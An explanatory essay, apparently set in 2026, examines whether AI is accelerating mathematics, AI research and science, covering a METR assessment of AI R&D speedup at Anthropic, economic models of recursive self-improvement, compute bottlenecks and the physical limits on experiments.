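Mathematical results from 2026 count against a general claim that agents stall before people do. Experts had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, yet one long run by a group of agents went far beyond their best bound. Astra did stall on most of the Epoch problems, but mathematicians had also failed to solve them. Raileanu's claim is more plausible for projects where nobody can say precisely what counts as progress. She calls this the main obstacle, because agents can search well once they have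 a good measure of progress, but researchers don't know how to score a promising dead end.

### Solving problems and finding them

People chose nearly all the mathematical problems above before the machines began. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures only the ability to solve problems, while in much of mathematics the harder part is finding the right question. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

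Even choosing among existing questions can matter. After OpenAI announced that Astra had constructed a kind of group that mathematicians had long looked for, two older models found proofs that such groups exist. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concludes that the barrier is often just asking a model the right question. After the announcement, everyone knew which question was worth another attempt, and possibly which answer to expect.

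A machine could generate endless true theorems, but most would interest nobody. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* describes a hypothetical system called "MathZero" that would start from the foundations, as AlphaZero started from the rules of its games, and try to rediscover human mathematics. Such a system might instead develop a separate mathematics that people find uninteresting. A small version of this problem appeared in the self-play experiments in Lean, where the Conjecturer wrote long, artificial statements. Raileanu suggests letting a language model judge which ideas people would find interesting, although the quality of its judgments would then limit the search.

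### Do solutions make later problems easier?

A feedback loop in mathematics needs solutions that help with further problems, and some AI solutions have done this. Quanta Magazine describes one from before August 2026 that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. Aletheia's proof for one Erdős problem led to a more general result, which mathematicians developed with AI help. AlphaEvolve's matrix method led to the two improved versions.

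These examples show that machine discoveries can be useful to others, but not that each discovery makes the next one easier. The growing number of solved Erdős problems doesn't show this either, because the models were also improving. Bloom also chose the Epoch problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another. However, seven of them concern the same type of set, and a single new idea might help with all seven.

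Proofs in Lean could strengthen the feedback. Once someone adds a theorem to Lean's shared library, later provers can use it without proving it again. Only a tiny part of published mathematics is in the library so far, so each addition could save later systems much work.

Epoch's experiment largely excluded this kind of help, since its agents had no internet access and their stored papers ended in 2022. One could measure how much the new solutions help by running the same model on the remaining problems with and without the 2026 proofs, on the same budget.

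## AI systems doing AI research

AI research can improve the tools used to do it, whereas a proof rarely makes the system that found it better at finding proofs. Researchers at an AI company use the models they build to help build the next ones. A model that writes good training code, for example, can help produce a successor that writes better training code. If each generation passes on a large enough gain, the loop could speed itself up as Good imagined.

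### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. On 5 November, they released a public version of their findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic gave METR far more information than outsiders usually get. According to METR's summary, which Zvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included test scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, the computing used in different kinds of training, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

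The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

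Unreleased models affect this estimate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw results for three of them, whose training runs finished between July and October. These results make it much harder to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Zvi notes that one could still argue this from the released models alone.

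| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 |

These figures come from different data, so they don't show the pace rising and falling from month to month. But they are all above 1, and they differ by less than METR's margin of error.

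### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI but stresses that this number is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the index rises at 1.9 times its old pace, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's contribution has grown during the year.

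Faster growth in computing power is the obvious alternative explanation, since larger training runs usually produce better models. When Mythos appeared, Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether chance or an unusually large increase in training compute could explain its results. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it can explain a faster pace only if its growth sped up. METR, which had Anthropic's figures for each kind of training, is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. But it lists other possible causes, such as more staff or a run of good ideas, among the reasons it may have overestimated AI's role.

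In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because a gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the whole company. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the report's employee survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said that well-calibrated answers are hard to get at all.

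The definition of a productivity gain also matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict one. A fourfold speedup of labor means the company would be just as happy to have no AI if its employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including time spent in meetings or thinking. The essay considers a fourfold gain from Mythos very unlikely by that definition.

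Outside estimates from earlier in 2026 are much lower than the Slack polls. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of the year and 1.6 a few months later. In a METR (2026) survey conducted between February and April, 349 technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Value and speed can differ because some of the work AI speeds up would not have been done without it. For example, a researcher may use AI to make an elaborate chart in ten minutes that would have taken hours by hand, but they would never have spent hours on it.

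A large gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. If 55% of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest goes no faster, the whole takes 0.55/12 + 0.45, or about half, of the original time. This calculation doesn't show that the twelvefold figure is accurate, but even if it is, we can infer little about overall progress from it unless we know what share of the work it covers.

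Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher achieves, but others at METR disagree.

One simple model shows how the inference works. Let a be the share of their time that researchers spend on code, and let

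research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

If Anthropic's staff divide their time as before and produce eight times as much code, research output rises by a factor of 8^a, where a is the share of their time spent on coding. That factor is 2 if the share is a third and about 1.5 if it is a fifth. The weak point is the assumption that new code is as good as old code. In a different setting, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. If half of Anthropic's new code were also useless, the staff would produce four times as much useful code as before, and research output would rise by a factor of about 1.6 if they spent a third of their time on coding.

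### A one-time boost or a loop

A doubled pace of progress doesn't by itself show that the feedback is growing. In the model C = E^r, progress depends on how fast total research effort E grows. Suppose this total would double every year without AI, and that AI then triples the effort added in every later year but gets no better at helping. The total doubles twice in the first year with AI, so the pace of progress doubles, but growth then slows back toward one doubling a year.

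| Year | New effort without AI | New effort with AI | Total effort at year's end | Doublings during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 22 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 46 | 1.1 |

The total starts at 1. In the first year, progress is twice as fast as it would have been, as METR found at Anthropic. In later years the pace falls back toward its old rate of one doubling a year, even though AI still triples everyone's effort, because the higher level of effort has become the new starting point. This holds for any value of r, since r affects progress equally before and after the boost.

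To keep the doubled pace, AI would have to multiply research effort by 3 in the first year, 6 in the second, 12 in the third and 24 in the fourth. A lasting acceleration therefore requires AI to quickly keep getting more useful for research. Before it saw the data, METR expected little acceleration for a similar reason. It thought that, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on computing, a marked speedup would need a remarkable increase in some other input.

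The gain reported in Anthropic's staff polls doubled within months, which suggests that AI is becoming more useful, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. But the faster trend is only about a year old. If the index keeps rising at twice its old pace through 2027 without faster growth in staff or computing, a one-time boost would become a poor explanation for the trend.

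### What outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

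Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but secrecy also prevents anyone who reads the hidden evidence differently from making their case.

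METR's independence lends its findings some credibility. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models. This matters because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and faster research could appeal to investors. METR was also willing to embarrass the company. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The statement that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2 was literally true of METR's figure of 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a lower number.

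The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view.

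On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the filing concerned the company's course rather than any one model. McCandlish had promised a fuller analysis of the speed of progress within weeks. By 12 November Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination. Anthropic didn't identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

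A forecast can be a sensible basis for a safety rule, since a company that waits for benchmark trends learns about faster research only after it has happened. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI research speeds itself up, because outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast until the company publishes it or the models arrive.

### Agents working alone

The speedup at Anthropic comes mainly from people working with AI. Employees told METR that fully autonomous contributions still played a smaller part, though METR saw signs that this would change soon. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company wrote in November that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to meeting it.

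*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a small experiment from July in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the two papers judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

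Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have spent months on a question may favor their own way of answering it. Both companies have also released stronger models since then. Still, the agents could run the experiments but could not turn them into research that specialists accepted. This fits the pattern at Anthropic and resembles the experience with DeepScientist, where few of the tested ideas worked.

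When AI systems do only part of the research, the work left to people becomes the bottleneck. For the feedback loop to continue, models must also get better at choosing questions, recognizing misleading results and deciding when to give up.

The recursive gain test from *From Grind to Grasp* is whether a system helps produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work. Anthropic's closest thing to such evidence is the doubling in reported productivity between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, but it rests on the same Slack polls. A better test would give an older and a newer model the same research task, starting model and computing budget, and compare what they produce. Repeating this over several generations would show whether the gains grow or shrink.

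### How strong are the returns?

If AI systems took over the research, the returns parameter r would determine whether progress sped up or leveled off. Estimates of r for AI software usually measure capability as efficiency, or how little computing a program needs to reach a given result.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) started from the computer vision figure and, after several adjustments, estimated r at about 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Their estimate is close to the value of about 1 that Davidson and colleagues give elsewhere.

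Within that range, progress could slow down or speed up. If machines did all the research and the first doubling of efficiency took 12 months, the second would take 34 months with r = 0.4, about 11 with r = 1.2 and 7 with r = 3.6. The central estimate, r = 1.2, implies only slight acceleration.

Estimating r more precisely is difficult because records of research effort are poor. A count of published authors leaves out work that companies keep secret, and a count of employees gives a new hire the same weight as the inventor of an important method. Past researchers also had more and better computers every year, so an estimate based only on the number of people includes some of what the computers contributed. In that case, r would be lower for a company that multiplied its researchers but not its computers. METR had access to Anthropic's staff numbers and its record of algorithmic efficiency,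 the kinds of data that could narrow the range.

### A thousand researchers and the same computers

Automated AI research needs computing power to run experiments as well as to run the AI agents. A new training method might work in a small model and fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it on a large one. If a company had a thousand times as many capable researchers but no more computers, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments.

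Economists describe such situations with a production function that combines two inputs. Let L be research labor, human or artificial, and K the computing available for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. The rate of research is then

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a reflects how important labor is, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is close to zero, research needs labor and computing in nearly fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels per body. If σ is large, a clever enough researcher can make up for almost any shortage of computers. At σ = 1 the formula becomes L^a × K^(1 − a).

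With a = 0.5 and no additional computing, extra labor has the following effect on the rate of research.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

With σ = 0.5, an unlimited supply of highly capable AI labor would only double the pace of research, whereas with σ = 2, a thousandfold increase in labor would speed it up 266-fold. Any σ below 1 leads to a ceiling, but if σ is just below 1, the ceiling is high enough to allow a large acceleration first.

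METR's result doesn't show which of these rows is correct. A doubled pace is possible in all of them, but in the first it would be close to the maximum speedup.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on the large fall in the price of computing relative to researchers' salaries over that decade. The more the companies responded by increasing computing per researcher, the easier it must be to substitute computing for researchers.

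The companies used far more computing per researcher, and the first estimate of σ was about 2.6. But the largest models had grown too. A company with 100 times as much computing can run no more full-scale experiments than before if its full-scale models also take 100 times as much computing to train. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, which measured computing relative to the size of the leading models and put σ at about zero.

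The first of these two estimates is closer to the truth if researchers can test most ideas on small models and predict how the results will scale, and the second is closer if important effects appear only at full scale. Practice lies somewhere in between, since companies base many decisions on small runs but are still surprised by large ones. The data cover only four companies, whose spending outsiders must partly guess. They also describe human researchers, and machines might find ways to learn more from each experiment.

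The compute bottleneck also changes the threshold for r. In the middle case, σ = 1, with computing held fixed, doubling AI capability raises the rate of research by a factor of only 2^a instead of 2, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. Acceleration then requires r to be greater than 1/a. With a = 0.5, the threshold is 2 rather than 1. At r = 1.2, successive doublings that would take 12, 11 and 10 months without the bottleneck take 12, 15 and 19 months with it. A bottleneck much milder than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate can therefore turn acceleration into slowdown.

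Companies keep buying computers, so when progress accelerates as AI labor grows, the cause may be the added computing power rather than the labor. How long these purchases can continue depends on the supply of chips and electricity.

### When feedback can sustain itself

Whitfill returned to the question with Tom Cunningham of METR in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR published on 22 July 2026. It discusses a new paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself.

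METR's later finding that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic doesn't answer this question, because AI can account for most of a gain even when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose that people make a 10% improvement to a model, and that the better model helps them find a further improvement worth a fraction g of the first. That one leads to another, again smaller by the same fraction, and so on. The total is

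10% / (1 − g)

With g = 0.5 the total is 20%, and with g = 0.8 it is 50%. In the second case, 40 of the 50 percentage points come from feedback, so AI is responsible for 80% of the gain, the same share that METR estimates for Anthropic's acceleration. The sequence still dies out unless people keep adding new improvements, because it would sustain itself only if g reached 1. A large share for AI therefore does not imply an explosion, although METR's 80% is not a measurement of g.

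Under the same formula, the transition could be abrupt, because small gains in the usefulness of AI have larger and larger effects near the threshold. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 20% to 25%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 50% to 100%. A company that measured only its present pace could therefore underestimate how close it was to the threshold. Anthropic has admitted in its investor filings that it once failed to notice an acceleration until after it had happened.

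### Will it keep accelerating?

The best evidence for further acceleration is that METR considered limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and found none that would prevent progress over the next 12 months. But this finding doesn't rule out obstacles to faster progress. METR also changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Because Anthropic redacted the analysis, other researchers can't tell which obstacles came closest to mattering.

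In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead the research as a whole by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. However, Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and a rising share is weak evidence of how difficult that work is. Companies naturally hand over the easiest work first, so the last 10% could take longer to automate than the first 90%. As long as people do that last 10% at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast.

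Other forecasts are slower. In February 2026, Kwa used a simple model with eight parameters to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032. An earlier date is more likely now than it seemed then, because METR found more acceleration than forecasters had expected. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Forecasters' surprise at the first doubling is a reason to take a second one seriously, but it doesn't establish when full automation will arrive.

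Skeptics point out that benchmarks favor tasks with clear answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so a model could improve quickly on them but slowly at the vaguer parts of research. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated, apparently starting with the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. METR says its own estimate could be too high for the same reason. It also notes that Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison.

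There are two good replies to this objection. METR says its index has sometimes understated improvements in practical use. Also, much of AI research is easy to check, since anyone can measure whether a program runs faster or a model makes fewer errors. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore be enough to strengthen the loop, even if models remain poor at vaguer work. AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's training code were checkable in this way, although they saved only about 1% of training time.

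The 2024 acceleration is also a reason for caution about the present one. In 2024, a new training method raised the pace across the industry when models could contribute little to research. The present acceleration could also be due to a good idea that people had, with AI getting some of the credit. METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup is evidence against this, but the estimate is uncertain and the supporting data are mostly not public.

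Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026 that progress was slowing. He pointed to OpenAI's tests on real research tasks, where he saw no improvement from recent models. If AI research were speeding itself up, one would expect to see early signs of it on such tasks. Naam wrote before METR published results from Anthropic's unreleased models, so his argument omits much of the new evidence. But METR studied a different company and mostly a different kind of task, so its findings don't refute his reading of OpenAI's tests.

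Public contests in AI research show less change than the figures from inside Anthropic. By August, agents had contributed several records to the NanoGPT speedrun without clearly changing its pace. Contestants have much less computing power and weaker models than Anthropic's staff, who can use a new model months before anyone outside the company. If the loop is already running faster, outsiders would therefore see it late.

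## Physical limits: experiments, energy and computing

AI research runs almost entirely on computers, so faster machines can speed up both the reasoning and the experiments. But a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, however good the AI that planned the experiment. Suppose experiments take 60% of a project's time, and reading, planning, analysis and writing take the other 40%. If AI makes the 40% instantaneous, the project still needs 60% of its original time, so it runs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast.

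### The arithmetic of one slow step

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about machines with many processors, and it is now called Amdahl's law. If a slow step takes a share s of the time and everything else becomes k times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

| Share of time spent on experiments | Speedup if all else is 10 times as fast | If all else is instantaneous |
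|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |

When experiments take 60% of the total time, a tenfold speedup of the other work already brings most of the possible gain. After that, researchers gain much more by shortening the experiments. Halving them would double the limit on the overall speedup to 3.33 times.

Amdahl's law assumes that the project needs the same experiments as before. A better planner might need only half as many, which helps as much as running each one in half the time. The law also describes only how long a single project takes. A company with enough laboratories could run a thousand projects side by side and make more discoveries per year, even if no project finished sooner.

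### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same idea to whole economies and call the tasks that hold back output weak links. The formula in the previous section for combining research labor and computing contains Amdahl's law as a special case. With the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.5, it becomes

R = 1 / (a/L + (1 − a)/K)

Let L be the amount of thinking, with a weight of a = 0.4, and K the amount of experimentation, fixed at 1. Unlimited thinking then raises the rate of research R to 1.67, as before. As with computing, the ceiling is higher if thinking can more easily replace experiments.

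In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled an economy in which machines take over both production and research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, they concluded that automation could in principle make growth explode, but that the sectors that are hard to improve hold it back. As automated tasks become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, and tasks that are slow to improve make up a growing share of the economy.

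Charles Jones has since developed this argument. In the journal version of his essay, *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. The working paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

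How long that takes depends heavily on the assumptions. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, use the history of automation to project its future. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their projections that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Both sides can therefore agree that weak links exist and still disagree about how soon machines will remove them.

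### Seven hours a week and a longer queue

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, looked for bottlenecks in scientists' own work. The study, from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists. The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week with AI, and they put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, this would let them do about 21% more work (40/33).

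Checking may use up some of that gain. Codreanu told Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours do not already account for checking, and scientists spend a quarter of them on it, the gain falls to about 15%.

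About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall notes that the participants came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Physical work is only part of the bottleneck. In an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu discussed results showing that nearly a quarter of participants were waiting mainly on experiments or data collection, including about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

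The survey did not measure how good the untested hypotheses were, and leaving poor ones untested would be no great loss. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) reports that Anna Pertl, a doctoral student, asked Google's Co-Scientist system for ways to attack MYC, a protein whose activity is uncontrolled in most cancers. Overnight the system produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one. When she later repeated the request with the time and budget of a doctorate as limits, it returned no viable hypothesis.

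Other evidence from laboratories supports this. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, reported in R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% in the wet lab, where scientists handle chemicals and living material. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) calls the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries short. Yet 98% of the scientists surveyed by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. But these were academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, and their most common reason was that they could finish research tasks faster, which helps little if those tasks are not the slow ones.

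### How long nature takes

In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, as Zitnik and colleagues note in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). Different kinds of test vary greatly in how long they take and how they can be sped up.

| What sets the pace | Typical duration | Parallel runs | Simulation | Better-chosen experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
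| Cell division | 20 minutes for fast bacteria, about a day for human cells | More treatments per round, same wait | Replaces some tests | Fewer rounds |
| Aging | 2–3 years for a mouse, about 80 for a person | More reliable results, same wait | Little help so far | Early signs of aging could replace lifespan |
| Clinical follow-up | Months to more than 5 years | Faster for common outcomes, not for delayed ones | Little help so far | Stronger drugs need shorter trials |
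| Astronomical events | Years to centuries | Watching more objects finds rare events sooner | Guides the search | Better choice of targets |
| Building large instruments | 10–20 years | Teams can build parts at the same time | Fewer prototypes | Existing instruments may suffice |

Growing a million human cells from one takes 20 doublings, or nearly three weeks at about one doubling a day. Starting with a thousand cells cuts this to ten doublings, and a laboratory can test many treatments at once in separate dishes. Neither method helps when each generation depends on the last. In 1988 Richard Lenski began growing 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* to watch them evolve. They go through six or seven generations a day. Adding more populations would show how repeatable evolution is, but they would not reach the 100,000th generation any sooner.

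Researchers who study aging would like a blood test or similar marker that shows within months whether a drug works. To trust such a marker, they must know that it predicts who later falls ill or dies. Stored blood from people whose later health is on record could provide some of this evidence without another long wait, but it could not show that a drug which improves the marker also extends life.

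The length of a clinical trial depends partly on how well the drug works. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients, and recruiting them takes time. COVID-19 vaccines received approval within nine months because they worked very well and infections were common enough to show the difference quickly. AI could therefore shorten trials by finding more effective drugs, without any change to the rules. But if a side effect takes five years to appear, enrolling more patients won't reveal it any sooner.

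Astronomers cannot cause the events they study, so they observe more of them by watching more of the sky. Only a few stars explode in our galaxy each century, and people last saw one of these explosions with the naked eye in 1604. Telescopes now find thousands of exploding stars a year by monitoring many other galaxies. Some measurements, however, still require a nearby explosion. When a star exploded in a neighboring galaxy in 1987, detectors picked up about two dozen neutrinos, particles that escape from the star's core. Most of the explosions that telescopes find are too distant for today's detectors to pick up their neutrinos.

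Large instruments take a long time to build. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, won approval in 1994 and circulated its first beam in 2008. AI could speed up the design of such instruments and catch faults in simulation. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI could expand physical production, argues that AI could also direct human workers well enough for them to match or exceed today's most productive workers. Once workers could not become any more efficient, further growth in production would need robots.

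Automated laboratories remove some of the waiting between steps, but the A-Lab still had to wait for its furnaces. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation is mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry and is much harder with animals.

### Fewer rounds

The number of experiments that must run in sequence matters as much as the length of each. Suppose that developing a treatment takes five rounds of mouse experiments, each with six months of testing and three months of analysis and planning, or 45 months in all. Instant analysis and planning would cut this to 30 months. If researchers could also test enough versions at once to finish in two rounds, the work would take 12 months.

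Parallel testing has its own limit, because the best second experiment often depends on the result of the first. If each result could call for any of ten next experiments, running every experiment that might be needed for three rounds at once would take 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments instead of 3. Six rounds would take 111,111. Good theories can rule out most of these experiments beforehand, and so can simulations if they are accurate enough.

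### What intelligence cannot hurry

Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks what would happen to science in the five to ten years after the arrival of AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei, who heads Anthropic and used to work in biology, lists five things that would still limit them:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines run at their own pace, and many experiments must follow one another.
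- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Chaotic systems resist prediction. If small errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days.
- **People.** Laws, habits and ethical rules slow many changes.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

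Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. He predicts AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. A few tools for measuring and changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, arguably account for more than half of progress in biology. He thinks discovering such tools depends mainly on talent. For example, biologists knew about the CRISPR system in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

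This is good evidence that ideas are sometimes the scarce input. However, the CRISPR example was chosen with hindsight. Bacteria have many other peculiar features, and nobody could have known in 1990 which would justify years of experiments.

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, but he is open to a thousand years' worth in five to ten years. Over ten years, that would be the same average rate. The two views are consistent if progress involves a fixed delay, because a decade allows several rounds of experiments that wouldn't fit in a single year, and many projects could go through those rounds at once.

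Some critics think Amodei overstates the limits. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, one reader objects that nobody can be confident a bottleneck is unavoidable when AI could give it more thought than civilization has given any subject. This is reasonable, since clever methods have often replaced slow ones. Another reader expects energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI surpasses the best experts in 2027 and humanity expands as fast as possible. That forecast is far too optimistic. Energy production would have to double about every three months for eight years and reach roughly 1/2,000 of the Sun's output, so factories in space would have to copy themselves at that pace, starting from almost nothing.

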